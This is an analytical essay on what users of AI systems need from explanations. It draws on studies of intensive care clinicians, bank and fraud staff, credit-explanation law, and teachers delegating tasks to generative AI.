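A standard example in favour of explanation is a model that learned that asthma protected patients from severe pneumonia. Asthma patients actually did better because hospitals were quick to give them intensive care. London replies that the model reflected the risk of death under normal treatment, and that even a simple system would learn how dangerous asthma is without treatment if it had data on treatment. Both sides seem to be right. The model could have passed a test of accuracy on past records, yet asthma patients might have died if a hospital had used it to decide who needed intensive care. Accuracy on past records is therefore not enough when a hospital will use the predictions to change treatment. But one expert could have spotted the problem by examining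 the model before the hospital used it, so the example doesn't show that every clinician needs reasons for every result.

Some papers argue that patients can't give informed consent if nobody can explain the AI's part in their care. The usual reply is that consent requires patients to understand risks and benefits, and a medicine's package leaflet describes side effects without explaining how the drug works. Blackman and Veerapen add that patients already consent to treatment for illnesses with no known cause.

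Supporters of explanation say it matters for fairness, because patients need reasons to appeal a decision and an opaque system can hide discrimination. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a human still makes the decision and can give reasons for it, and that explaining an algorithm does not improve biased data. Their first reply is weak if that person simply follows the software, because the only honest reason they could give is that the software recommended the decision.

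### What intensive care staff said

The staff Rahman and colleagues interviewed held views fairly close to London's. The researchers spoke to 7 doctors and 7 nurses from intensive care units in five Australian states and territories between February and July 2024. Half had more than 20 years' experience. Eleven had used decision support software, but none of it was AI-based. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included two cases from a tool that predicts, up to 8 hours ahead, when a patient's condition will trigger the hospital's early warning system.

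The model had correctly predicted the deterioration in both cases. For each patient, the participants saw two explanations, produced by different methods, that each listed three main factors. For one patient, the vital sign that set off the alarm was the top factor in one explanation and missing from the other. For the other patient, both explanations included the sign but ranked it differently.

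The disagreements did not worry the participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. A senior doctor could think of many examples of different evidence leading to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would probably always take an alert seriously, even with a poor explanation, because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. Six of the 14 said that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. The other eight did not necessarily disagree, because the researchers counted everyone who raised a point at least once, and the subject may not have come up with the others.

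This tolerance makes sense for an alert, which only tells staff to go and look at a patient, because they can form their own view at the bedside. One doctor trusted such a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. Six participants thought explanations mattered more for complex patients or decisions. One contrasted assigning a patient to a bed with diagnosing an apparent pneumonia that might be chronic lung disease.

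The participants also paid attention to the explanations. Twelve said they trusted a tool more when it fitted their own thinking, and a neonatal doctor preferred one of the two methods because it "fits with my ground truth". Choosing a method this way is risky, because even an explanation that names a vital sign as the cause of the alarm may not reflect how the tool reached its decision.

Nine participants wanted evidence that the tool was useful in practice. One doctor would trust a system more quickly if it had always outperformed the clinicians in a similar hospital with similar electronic systems. The participants also valued repeated studies by different investigators, and two wanted endorsement from respected colleagues, such as clinicians with expertise in deteriorating patients. Eleven said their trust would depend on using the tool and seeing whether its predictions came true. Rahman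 and colleagues conclude that explanations matter less as users gain this experience. These requests closely match the sources of extrinsic trust that Jacovi and colleagues describe.

Rahman and colleagues deliberately used only correct predictions in the interviews, to see whether a flawed explanation would lead clinicians to dismiss a sound prediction. The interviews therefore don't show how staff would react to a false alarm with a convincing explanation, or whether two conflicting explanations would help them notice that an alarm was false. They also don't cover patients the tool misses, since a missed patient produces no alert to explain. It is easy to rank accuracy above explanation when the prediction is accurate, but staff on a real ward don't yet know whether it is.

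### Why explanation methods disagree

Two methods can disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a model starts every patient at a 10% risk of deteriorating, adds 30 percentage points if the heart rate is above 110, and adds 2 points for each breath per minute above 16. A typical patient has a heart rate of 80 and takes 16 breaths a minute, so the risk is 10%. Another patient has a heart rate of 130 and takes 22 breaths a minute, so the risk is 10 + 30 + 12 = 52%.

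| Question | Heart rate | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|
| How much does this input raise the risk above a typical patient's? | 30 points | 12 points |
| How much would the risk fall if this input fell by one? | 0 points | 2 points |

Two faithful explanations can rank this patient's readings differently. SHAP, using the typical patient as its baseline, would put heart rate first. A method that makes small changes to the patient's record would put breathing first and give heart rate no weight, because a heart rate of 129 is still far above 110. LIME can behave like this if its changes are small enough.

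Explanations of real models can differ even more. Two blood pressure readings usually rise and fall together, so one method may credit the first reading while another splits the credit between them. Methods also differ in what they treat as typical, and LIME relies on random variations of the input, so its explanations can change from one run to the next.

All this makes it harder to check a model by comparing its reasons with one's own. A nurse who reads that heart rate was the main factor doesn't know which question the software answered, and another product might have named breathing for the same prediction. Designers could help by stating the question on the screen. Letting clinicians pick the explanation method they find most convincing would probably make checking even harder, since they would tend to pick the one that agreed with them.

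### When the system outperforms its user

If a system is much better than its user at a task, the user's reasoning is a poor check on it. A recent example is MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and a paper in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Most medical AI takes in all of a patient's information at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), but this system asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers arrive.

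*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

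EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in the *Science* version, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

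For a rough calculation, suppose the system is right in 83% of difficult cases and a doctor is right in 36%, whether or not the system is right. Out of 100 such cases, only the system would be right in about 53, and only the doctor in about 6. A doctor who overrode the system at every disagreement would score 36%, and one who never overrode it would score 83%. Even a doctor who always knew when to override would reach only 89%. An explanation that prompts more overriding would therefore be worth having only if it were very good at helping the doctor identify those 6 cases.

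But a doctor may recognise a right answer that they would never have thought of. In one case that Nori and colleagues describe, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary language model concluded that antibiotics were the cause and ordered a brain scan, at a total cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a toxicology test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795. A doctor can check that evidence without knowing how the model works. Users of very capable systems may need evidence about the patient more than an explanation of the software.

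All of this was simulated. A language model with access to the case file answered the questions and made up plausible results for tests the file did not mention. This seems to have worked well, since physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged only 8 as possible problems. A bigger limitation is that none of the patients in the difficult set was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there.

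The comparison with doctors was also somewhat unfair. The 21 physicians in the earlier version were all generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist, and they were not allowed to look anything up. This ban seems to have mattered, since in the later scores physicians with reference materials did 14 points better than those without. EconoTimes notes that the study included no specialist teams and did not show what would happen to real patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston.

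The lead appears smaller in actual emergency care. Human Progress quotes a report in *Science* on a language model that found the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about 67% of early emergency cases, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians. If we repeat the calculation with physicians at 52%, only the model would be right in about 32 cases out of 100 and only the physician in about 17, so the physician's view would still be a valuable check. Doctors can also see and hear the patient. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the researchers emphasise that their AI worked from text alone.

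### Knowing which predictions are wrong

An accuracy figure describes a group of patients, so a clinician can't use it to tell whether the prediction for a particular patient is wrong. It can also mislead a hospital whose patients differ from those in the original test. Suppose an alert goes off for 80% of the patients who deteriorate and 10% of those who don't. The table shows what would happen on two wards of 1,000 patients each.

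| | 20% of patients deteriorate | 2% of patients deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 160 | 16 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 90% |

Both wards use the same model, and its overall accuracy is slightly higher on the second. But six out of seven alerts there are false, so staff would probably soon stop responding. The Australian participants warned that too many false alarms would destroy their trust.

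Defenders of accuracy can reply that a hospital should test the system on its own patients and keep comparing its predictions with what happens. This would catch a problem as large as the one in the table, but smaller ones take time to detect. If 67 of the first 100 alerts are right, the true share could be from about 57% to 75%. Monitoring also becomes harder once staff act on the alerts. If a nurse calls a doctor in time and the patient recovers, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record. The pneumonia model made a similar error because successful treatment had hidden the danger in its data.

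Defenders of this view can offer a confidence level with each patient's prediction. Six of the 14 Australian participants wanted to see how certain the system was or where it might be biased, and one asked for "shades of confidence". Rahman and colleagues cite a finding that people trust an AI more when it shows higher confidence. Confidence levels help only if they are accurate, meaning that about 80% of predictions marked 80% certain come true. A hospital can check that without explaining the model, and a clinician could then examine a patient more closely when the prediction is marked 55% certain than when it is marked 95%.

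A model may report high confidence in a wrong prediction about a patient unlike any in its training data. An explanation might expose the error, for example by citing a heart rate of 300 that came from a loose sensor, although a simple check for impossible readings would catch that too. Confidence levels are least useful when the clinician has information that the model lacks. A confidence level of 90% would not help the nurse decide whether her patient's walk back from physiotherapy explains the alert.

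## The view that users need reasons they can act on or pass on: banking

A loan officer who rejects an applicant will probably have to say why, and few applicants would accept "the model is right nine times out of ten" as an answer. The officer may also have to defend the decision to a credit committee, an internal auditor or the public authority that supervises banks. None of these people can re-examine the applicant as a nurse can re-examine a patient, and it may take years to find out whether a borrower repays. On this view, a good explanation therefore gives them reasons they can use and pass on.

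The case for giving reasons is even stronger for the applicant than for the bank officer. Suppose the bank's record shows three missed payments, but two of them were by someone else with the same name. A test of the model's accuracy won't reveal the mistake, and the officer has no cause to suspect it. The applicant would see it at once if the refusal letter gave the number of missed payments. Reasons can also show an applicant grounds for contesting a decision, or what to change before applying again.

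Clinicians mostly want reasons so they can check a result themselves. Bank staff want that too, but they also need reasons that will satisfy somebody else. The risk is that a reason that is easy to pass on may not be the one the model used.

### From the application to the refusal letter

People who handle a credit application or a fraud alert have different jobs to do, so they need to know different things.

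| Person | Task | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Front office | Tell the customer the result and answer questions | The main reasons in plain words |
| Risk staff | Decide borderline cases and keep the model working | Which inputs drove a score, and how well the model performs over time |
| Fraud investigator | Clear a case or report it | What looks suspicious, how the facts fit together and what to check next |
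| Supervisor | Check that the bank controls its systems | How the bank built, tested and monitors the model, and who is accountable |
| Applicant | Correct, contest or change something | The facts the bank used, which ones counted most and what would have been enough |

At a bank branch, a one-sentence explanation may be enough. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) describe how a project manager who certifies AI systems adjusts the level of detail to the audience. The person at the end of the process gets something like "no, because your balance is too low", while explanations become more technical closer to the developers and auditors.

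A borderline application may go to an underwriter, who decides whether the bank should take the risk. Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, in *Identifying XAI User Needs* (2024), studied a company that lends to businesses. Its software estimates the chance that a request will be approved and lists the three factors that mattered most. A salesperson who used to be an underwriter there wanted "digestible information that I can do something with", and regarded the data as a good starting point that needed qualitative information as well. For example, the software might give a restaurant a lower estimate because its sales fell, when the underwriter knows that roadworks closed the street for six months. Seeing falling sales on the list, the underwriter can tell where that knowledge matters.

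Other risk staff are responsible for the whole model, so reasons for a single refusal are of little use to them. One project manager told Evite and colleagues about quarterly checks of a model's errors, which can reveal problems such as a "dip in the input data".

### What a fraud investigator needs

Suppose a student's account, usually almost empty, receives nine payments from different people in two days, and most of the money then goes abroad. A feature attribution might list the number of payers, the speed of the transfer and the foreign destination. These facts fit a common crime in which a gang pays someone to move stolen money through their account, but they also fit a student who collected money from friends and booked a group holiday. The investigator needs to know how the facts fit together and what would distinguish the two possibilities, such as who owns the account abroad.

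The second company in the study by Kim and colleagues supplies software that detects fraud in insurance claims. The software shows a risk score and the five factors that contributed most to it. A consultant there said customers missed "the full scenario of why this hit". An engineer said investigators could see why the model had flagged a claim but asked, "okay, but what do you want me to do with this?"

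People at both companies wanted explanations that pointed to a next step and that they could combine with other information about the case. Only those at the fraud company asked for a coherent story. Kim and colleagues suggest that separate factors work well enough for credit approval because it is more like checking a list of conditions. They also reviewed 73 studies that tested explanations with users, and only one had examined whether users could act on the explanations.

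The researchers interviewed only five people at each company. At the fraud company, all five were developers or consultants, so we know the investigators' needs only second-hand. The complaints are still fairly credible, since developers have little motive to invent faults in their own product.

A story can also mislead. If software presented the student as a criminal in a fluent paragraph, an investigator might be slower to think of the holiday than if it had listed three separate facts. Time pressure would probably make this worse. An analyst at an electronic money company told Evite and colleagues that financial crime investigators must "clear the cases in one to three days". Investigators with such a deadline benefit from an explanation that includes what to check next, but they also have a reason to accept the first plausible story.

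### What finance professionals put first

Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 people between April and November 2025, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten worked at commercial banks and five at companies that sell AI. The others came from consultancies, development banks and the electronic money company. Each participant ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed by importance and explained the order. The researchers don't report how many people ranked each criterion first, because they used the ranking mainly to get people talking.

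This was sensible, since the same rank could mean opposite things. Some participants put compliance at the top because a bank can't use a system without it. Others put it low because they took it for granted, and one ranked it last because the tool could only draw on a limited set of internal information. Similarly, one person treated accuracy as secondary, calling it a "solved problem" because the models that regulators allow are so stable.

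Evite and colleagues conclude from the reasons people gave that accuracy and compliance are preconditions for adoption. A participant from a bank's research business said that a client who got an inaccurate answer "would never use the tool again". Ease of understanding determines whether people adopt a system that meets both conditions, while cost and speed limit what is feasible. Staff would not have used one customer service tool if it had taken an hour to respond, because they "would rather type". Cost matters for explanations in particular, because finding counterfactuals for a big model can take "a very expensive search".

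The clearest example of a failed explanation came from a developer whose bank scored customers on unusual data, such as how often they logged in to its app or used cash machines. The developer showed SHAP plots to the business team. "The business would not understand it," the developer recalled. "They were so used to the regression coefficients."

The confusion is understandable, because a team that expects one number per input gets a different number for each customer. In the loan example, the coefficient for income is 0.5 points per £1,000 for everybody, but the SHAP value for income is −2 for an applicant who earns £26,000 and +5 for one who earns £40,000. In a more complicated model, two customers with the same income can have different SHAP values. The developer solved the problem by sorting the inputs into linear, inverse and complex ones, which matched how the team already thought.

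That translation gave the team something to discuss but removed information. A manager who learns that an input is "complex" knows only that it has no simple effect. The bank later expanded its credit card base by 40%, which shows that the model was commercially useful, but not that the team understood it. Some firms now use language models to put SHAP values into plain words, which may also remove information.

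Only four of the 20 interviewees were analysts, so the interviews are better evidence about people who build, manage and sell these systems than about those who use them every day. Most interviewees worked in Europe, where regulation is strict. One manager at an AI vendor said explainability was "for the regulator mostly". An executive at another vendor, in a region with weaker rules, said "I don't really get the questions". The demand for reasons in banking may therefore come partly from regulation rather than from the work itself. Defenders of this view can reply that regulation exists because somebody has to answer to the customer, but a reason that satisfies a regulator won't necessarily help a customer.

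### Dutch banks and their supervisors in 2021

An earlier study, *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), found that one Dutch bank withheld a model's reasons from the staff who processed mortgage applications, to stop them gaming the system. The model used about 10 inputs to mark applications with traffic-light colours. The study drew on 13 interviews with 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities.

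The bank had good reason to worry that an employee who knew slightly more income would turn an application green might be tempted to count some irregular overtime as salary. Some people can also exploit any reason that people can act on. But an employee who sees only a red light can't tell the customer what was wrong, or notice that the model has used an outdated figure. This was probably acceptable at the bank because the model ran alongside ordinary business rules, and Dutch lending standards already explained most refusals. Kuiper and colleagues spoke to technical and supervising staff, so the study doesn't show how the employees who saw the colours felt about them.

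In another of the study's cases, software for detecting money laundering gave investigators SHAP output with each alert. The bank considered investigators the most important audience for explanations. Treating them differently from mortgage staff makes sense, because someone processing mortgages may benefit from an approval, while an investigator has less to gain from changing a result. At a second bank, the newer models gave analysts more information than the old rules had, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed suspicious transactions.

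In consumer credit, one bank considered its model developers the main audience for explanations. The people interviewed there thought they could explain the model to customers too, but they would first have to learn which kinds of explanation different groups could follow. An adviser usually spoke to the customer anyway.

Kuiper and colleagues also showed banks and supervisors a list of ten kinds of information about an AI system, including the reasons for a particular result, the training data, the system's accuracy and the people accountable for it. The supervisors considered all ten relevant to their work in every case. For consumer credit, one bank considered all ten relevant, while another chose only six. For money laundering, one bank chose only four. The researchers present this as a gap between banks and supervisors, but the banks also differed considerably from each other. Some of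 their employees may have known less about the law.

Supervisors and banks also seem to have misread each other about which models were allowed. The supervisors said they did not, in principle, rule out any type of AI. Yet banks mostly used simple models. In credit risk, a bank had to run a new model alongside the old one for at least three years before approval. Two project managers at one bank later told Evite and colleagues that the European authorities do not allow black-box models in decision-making. Banks may treat a complex model as forbidden, even if it is not, because they expect years of questions about it.

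### Principal reasons and counterfactuals

US lenders that refuse credit have long had to send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons, in practice no more than four. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare this practice with counterfactual explanations. The official sample form includes reasons such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

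Official guidance suggests two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different main reasons. Suppose somebody who earns £16,000 and has 2 missed payments applies to the bank in the loan example. They score 33, so the bank refuses. Compared with the average for all applicants, they lose 7 points on income and 10 on missed payments, so missed payments are the main reason. If applicants who only just passed earn £26,000 and have 1.7 missed payments on average, the applicant loses 5 points on income and 3 on missed payments compared with them, so income is the main reason.

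Both notices would be true, but neither would explain how to get the loan. A counterfactual explanation would tell the applicant that they would have passed with 1 missed payment, or with an income of £30,000.

Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons justify a decision, because people deserve to know what weighed most heavily against them, while counterfactuals show people how to get a different result. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal therefore usually needs the principal reasons, and one who wants to reapply needs a counterfactual. To correct a mistake, the applicant also has to see the figures the bank used. A notice that lists only "missed payments" may not show that the bank has recorded three of them.

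Using a counterfactual for the wrong purpose can hide the main reason for a decision, because a search for the easiest change will pass over anything the applicant can't change. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual could conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and could mislead applicants into thinking they had control over the outcome. This objection is serious because the US law behind the notices is meant to prevent discrimination.

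The lender also has to decide which counterfactual to give, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. Because most lenders also set the interest rate, a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without revealing that a different change would have led to a cheaper one. Offering several counterfactuals would help, but each one reveals more of the model, and lenders want to protect their models from competitors and gaming.

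### When other facts change

A counterfactual holds everything else constant, but in real life other things often change too. Suppose the bank also adds 3 points for each year in the applicant's current job. An applicant who has been in her job for four years scores 34, and the bank tells her that with £12,000 more income she would have reached 40 and passed. She finds a new job that pays £12,000 more. The extra income adds 6 points, but she loses the 12 points for her four years, so following the bank's advice has lowered her score to 28. She would have passed without a raise if she had stayed in her old job for two more years.

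Barocas and colleagues use a similar case to argue that lenders should not treat a change in an input as an action. An applicant who is told only about her income also doesn't learn what she must keep the same. She may not know that the bank considers length of employment.

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it and reapply at 34. By then her age and income will also have changed, and if the bank's model is complex, either change might lead to a refusal. She might even be refused for saving too much. Günther and colleagues show that in a random forest, a common type of model, moving further in the recommended direction can turn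 an approval back into a refusal. A bank would have little reason to want such a model, but the applicant can't tell whether it has one.

They propose that lenders add a short card stating when the advice holds. Their example, for a model trained on old German credit data, advises the applicant to open a savings account with at least 100 Deutschmarks. The advice remains valid with higher savings, but not if the applicant also opens a current account, as someone putting their finances in order might well do. The card adds that a new job or more dependants may change the decision. It also states that similar applicants under 26.5 years old get the same result, which suggests that the model takes age into account, a fact that a plain counterfactual would have hidden.

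The card improves on a bare counterfactual because the bank, which can test the model, finds the exceptions. But Günther and colleagues haven't tested the card with applicants, and *Credit where credit is due*, from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, found in an experiment that more information can make consumers worse at challenging errors. The card also can't protect applicants if the bank replaces its model before they reapply. Wachter and colleagues proposed that a bank should treat a counterfactual as a promise and lend to anyone who meets its conditions. That would make the advice reliable, but the bank would sometimes have to make loans that its newer model predicted would fail.

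### What UK applicants say they want

For *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025) surveyed 62 members of the public and 37 bank employees. Of the public, 98.4% thought a bank should explain a refused loan, and 65.6% thought it very important to have a legal right to an explanation. Of the bank employees, 86.5% supported a mandatory right to an explanation when an automated process rejects an application, and 51.3% thought this right should take priority over the bank's trade secrets.

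These figures are weak evidence about the population as a whole. The researchers recruited the public through email and social media, and people who care about AI or have had trouble with a bank were probably more likely to respond. Respondents could also say they wanted an explanation without giving anything up. The employees' answers are more informative because their employers would have to provide the explanations, but all of them came from two banks.

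In the survey, 83.3% of public respondents wanted an explanation to include the full list of criteria, 81.7% wanted the bank's concerns about the application, and only 43.3% wanted to know what part AI had played. People seem to care more about the decision than about the technology. The employees also favoured giving the criteria, but the bank's concerns were their least popular option. Those concerns are probably what an applicant would most need to contest a refusal.

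In a free-text answer, one member of the public suggested that banks should advise applicants on how to improve their chances. This does not seem to have been one of the survey's options, so the survey can't show whether applicants prefer such advice to a list of criteria. Lui and colleagues still provide some evidence against a narrow version of this view, in which a counterfactual is all an applicant needs.

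### Legal duties in December 2026

The table shows the main duties that apply when a lender scores an individual.

| Law | Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The lender gives the principal reasons for a refusal | In force |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The person can get an explanation of a solely automated decision | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The system's provider gives the lender what it needs to interpret the output | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
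| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system allows effective human oversight | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The lender explains the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Not postponed, but its present effect is unclear |

Under the US regulation that Barocas and colleagues describe, a lender "must disclose the actual reasons for denial". A lender that uses a complex model therefore needs a method that can find those reasons, although the regulation does not specify how to choose among them.

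The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union have strengthened these rules. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), in December 2023, the court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the formal decision. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), in early 2025, the court confirmed that people have a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions, as Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports. The court also accepted that it may be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

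The UK has moved in the other direction. According to Oxford Law Blogs, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK's version of the GDPR rule on automated decisions with a more permissive one. A few months earlier, Lui and colleagues had called for a stronger statutory right.

The AI Act classes software that scores individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. This classification has an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, and it does not cover loans to companies. Fraud investigators and business underwriters therefore can't rely on these provisions for the explanations they want. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments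 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A private bank already using a system by then will have to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on a high-risk AI system seriously affects them. Unlike the GDPR rule, it can apply when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that classify credit scoring systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and it is uncertain whether an applicant can use the right before then. Even when it takes full effect, Article 86 does not expressly require a lender to say what would have been enough for approval.

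## The view that users need output they can check: teachers and students

A teacher who asks a chatbot for a twelve-question test on a textbook chapter can compare the questions with the chapter and see which ones fit. She doesn't need to know how the model wrote them. A loan officer can't check a credit score this way. On this view, people who can inspect the output need sources, marking criteria and the ability to edit more than they need an explanation of how the model works.

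When users can check the output, it also matters less whether the explanation is faithful. Suppose an AI takes two marks off an essay and comments that the student never considers the opposing argument. The teacher can look for that argument in the essay and restore the marks if it is there. If it isn't, the deduction is fair, even if the model had some other reason for it. A doctor who receives a plausible but false reason for a risk score can't check the score in this way.

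### What teachers in Punjab hand over to AI

Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. The interviews were in Urdu, English or a mix of the two. They asked the teachers about eleven tasks, from writing a short quiz to communicating with parents. For each task, they asked whether the teacher would use AI, in what form, what would need checking or editing, and whom an error would affect. They sorted the answers into twelve kinds of work, ten of which appear below.

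| Task | Teachers (of 13) who accepted an AI draft or more | Unclear | What teachers check the result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson plans | 9 | 0 | Syllabus |
| Quizzes and tests | 9 | 0 | Textbook |
| Presentations | 7 | 0 | Syllabus |
| Worksheets | 7 | 4 | Textbook and knowledge of the pupils |
| Marking quizzes | 6 | 1 | Rubric or answer key |
| Feedback to students | 6 | 4 | Rubric and the teacher's reading of the work |
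| Report-card comments | 4 | 6 | Knowledge of the student |
| Messages to parents | 3, and 1 for some messages | 5 | Relationship with the family |
| Encouragement | 2 | 0 | Knowledge of the student |
| Learning objectives | 0 | 2 | The teacher's own goals |

Farooq and colleagues call this pattern standard-anchored delegation. Teachers hand over a task when a standard outside the model defines a correct result and they can state and apply that standard. They can give the model the standard beforehand or check the output against it afterwards. One teacher would let AI mark written work only if the request included the full rubric. Another asked AI for a twelve-question paper and found only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for question papers because checking them against the textbook made the risk manageable.

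Teachers can also check output against something only they know. Eleven teachers did not use AI for encouragement or emotional support, which depend on knowing the student. Of the two who did, one described the student's circumstances to the AI before accepting a draft, and the other weighed its suggestions against the student's situation.

The need for output that users can check explains less about how teachers handle learning objectives. Farooq and colleagues argue that teachers kept the job of setting objectives for themselves because objectives are the standard for judging the rest of the lesson. But the interviewers had asked about using AI to format objectives, so it isn't surprising that most teachers limited it to formatting and suggestions. Teachers could also check an AI's objectives against the curriculum, as the researchers acknowledge.

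Quiz marking is a clearer exception. Although a quiz has an answer key, only one of the six government-school teachers accepted substantial help with marking, compared with four of the five in private schools. Those who refused said students expected to see the teacher's own effort. Farooq and colleagues conclude that teachers needed a standard before they would delegate, but having one was not always enough.

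The sample is small, and the researchers did not observe anyone at work. They also point out that Pakistani schools follow textbooks closely and prepare students for set examinations, which gives the textbook unusual authority. A teacher with more freedom over what to teach would have fewer such standards to check AI output against.

### Trust and distrust among American instructors

For *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 178 instructors at one US university in March 2024, after inviting about 1,000. Most had never used generative AI for the teaching tasks in the survey. The instructors rated six statements about trust and six about distrust, and factor analysis separated the two sets. Some scored high on both, which Lyu and colleagues take as a sign that trust and distrust can coexist.

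That conclusion agrees with the chatbot study by Scharowski and colleagues, but the way Lyu and colleagues worded their statements made it likely. The trust statements are mostly about benefits, such as making instructors more efficient, and the distrust statements are mostly about harm, such as weakening students' skills, so an instructor can easily believe both. Lyu and colleagues also split each score at its median to form their four groups, which would place some people in the group with high trust and high distrust unless the two scores were almost exact opposites.

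In their written answers, many instructors described an approach that Lyu and colleagues call "trust, but verify", a phrase an emergency physician in Atlanta also used. One instructor had ChatGPT summarise census data for a class and checked a sample of the figures. Another used AI to outline a lesson plan but still had to gather the materials. A third had students use AI to summarise thousands of reports and summarise some of them by hand, to see how well the AI worked. None of these checks required an explanation of the model.

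Checking a sample saves time but can miss errors. If an instructor checks 20 figures at random and finds no mistakes, up to about 14% of all the figures could still be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a class discussion but would not be for marks, because each wrong mark affects a particular student.

### AI feedback on a teacher's own lessons

Teachers are sometimes assessed themselves. For *ClassMind*, Qu, Wen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 75 US teachers and interviewed four high-school teachers and two instructional coaches, who watch lessons and advise the teacher. Teachers complained that a coach might see "just five minutes" of a lesson and give vague advice without evidence. The coaches would trust an AI more if it tied its observations to professional frameworks, the published criteria that schools already use to judge teaching.

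Qu and colleagues built a system based on these requests. It analyses a video of a whole lesson and links each comment to a criterion and to a moment in the recording. If it reports that the teacher answered her own question in the twelfth minute, she can check by watching that part of the video.

Six other teachers tried the system on videos of someone else's lesson, imagining it was their own. One recognised a student in the feedback who had kept trying to interject, and was impressed that the system had detected this. A maths teacher praised it for catching an imprecise mathematical term. Her evaluator was a science specialist who often watched her teach for only 10 to 15 minutes a year.

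These teachers could check the evidence, but several still asked for "more detail on why something was flagged". A timestamp can show that something happened, but not why it was a weakness. For example, one teacher found it nitpicky that the system treated a dropped marker as a classroom management problem. Another agreed with the feedback but did not understand the framework's labels, so the criteria didn't help her check it. Timestamps also can't show what the system overlooked.

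The teachers trusted the system more when its output matched what they had noticed themselves. As with clinicians, such agreement is only weak evidence that the system is right. The teachers also had less at stake in the role-play, since criticism of a stranger's lesson is easier to accept than criticism of one's own. In the survey, 72% of teachers were comfortable with AI feedback on their lesson plans, but 52% were uncomfortable with AI analysing how they interact with students.

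### Predictions about students

A warning that a student may fail is harder to check than a lesson plan. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a risk category and an estimated probability of on-time graduation for students in grades 6 to 9. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system used more than 40 facts about each student, and the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores. A teacher who reads that a twelve-year-old has a 62% chance of graduating on time can't check that number against a textbook or rubric, and the outcome is years away.

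Reasons would give the teacher somewhere to start. If the main factor is 15 recent absences, she can check the register, and she may know that the child was recovering from an operation. If it is a run of poor maths marks, she can arrange extra help. Like the HIV clinicians, one of the teachers in Punjab knew something that the data left out. He used AI to analyse his students' marks, but would not let a forecast based on marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital.

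Defenders of checking could say that a list of absences is just more output to check, since the teacher can compare it with the register. They would be partly right. She can verify that the child missed 15 days, but not that 15 absences should lower the chance of graduating by, say, 20 percentage points. For that she has to rely on tests of the model's accuracy.

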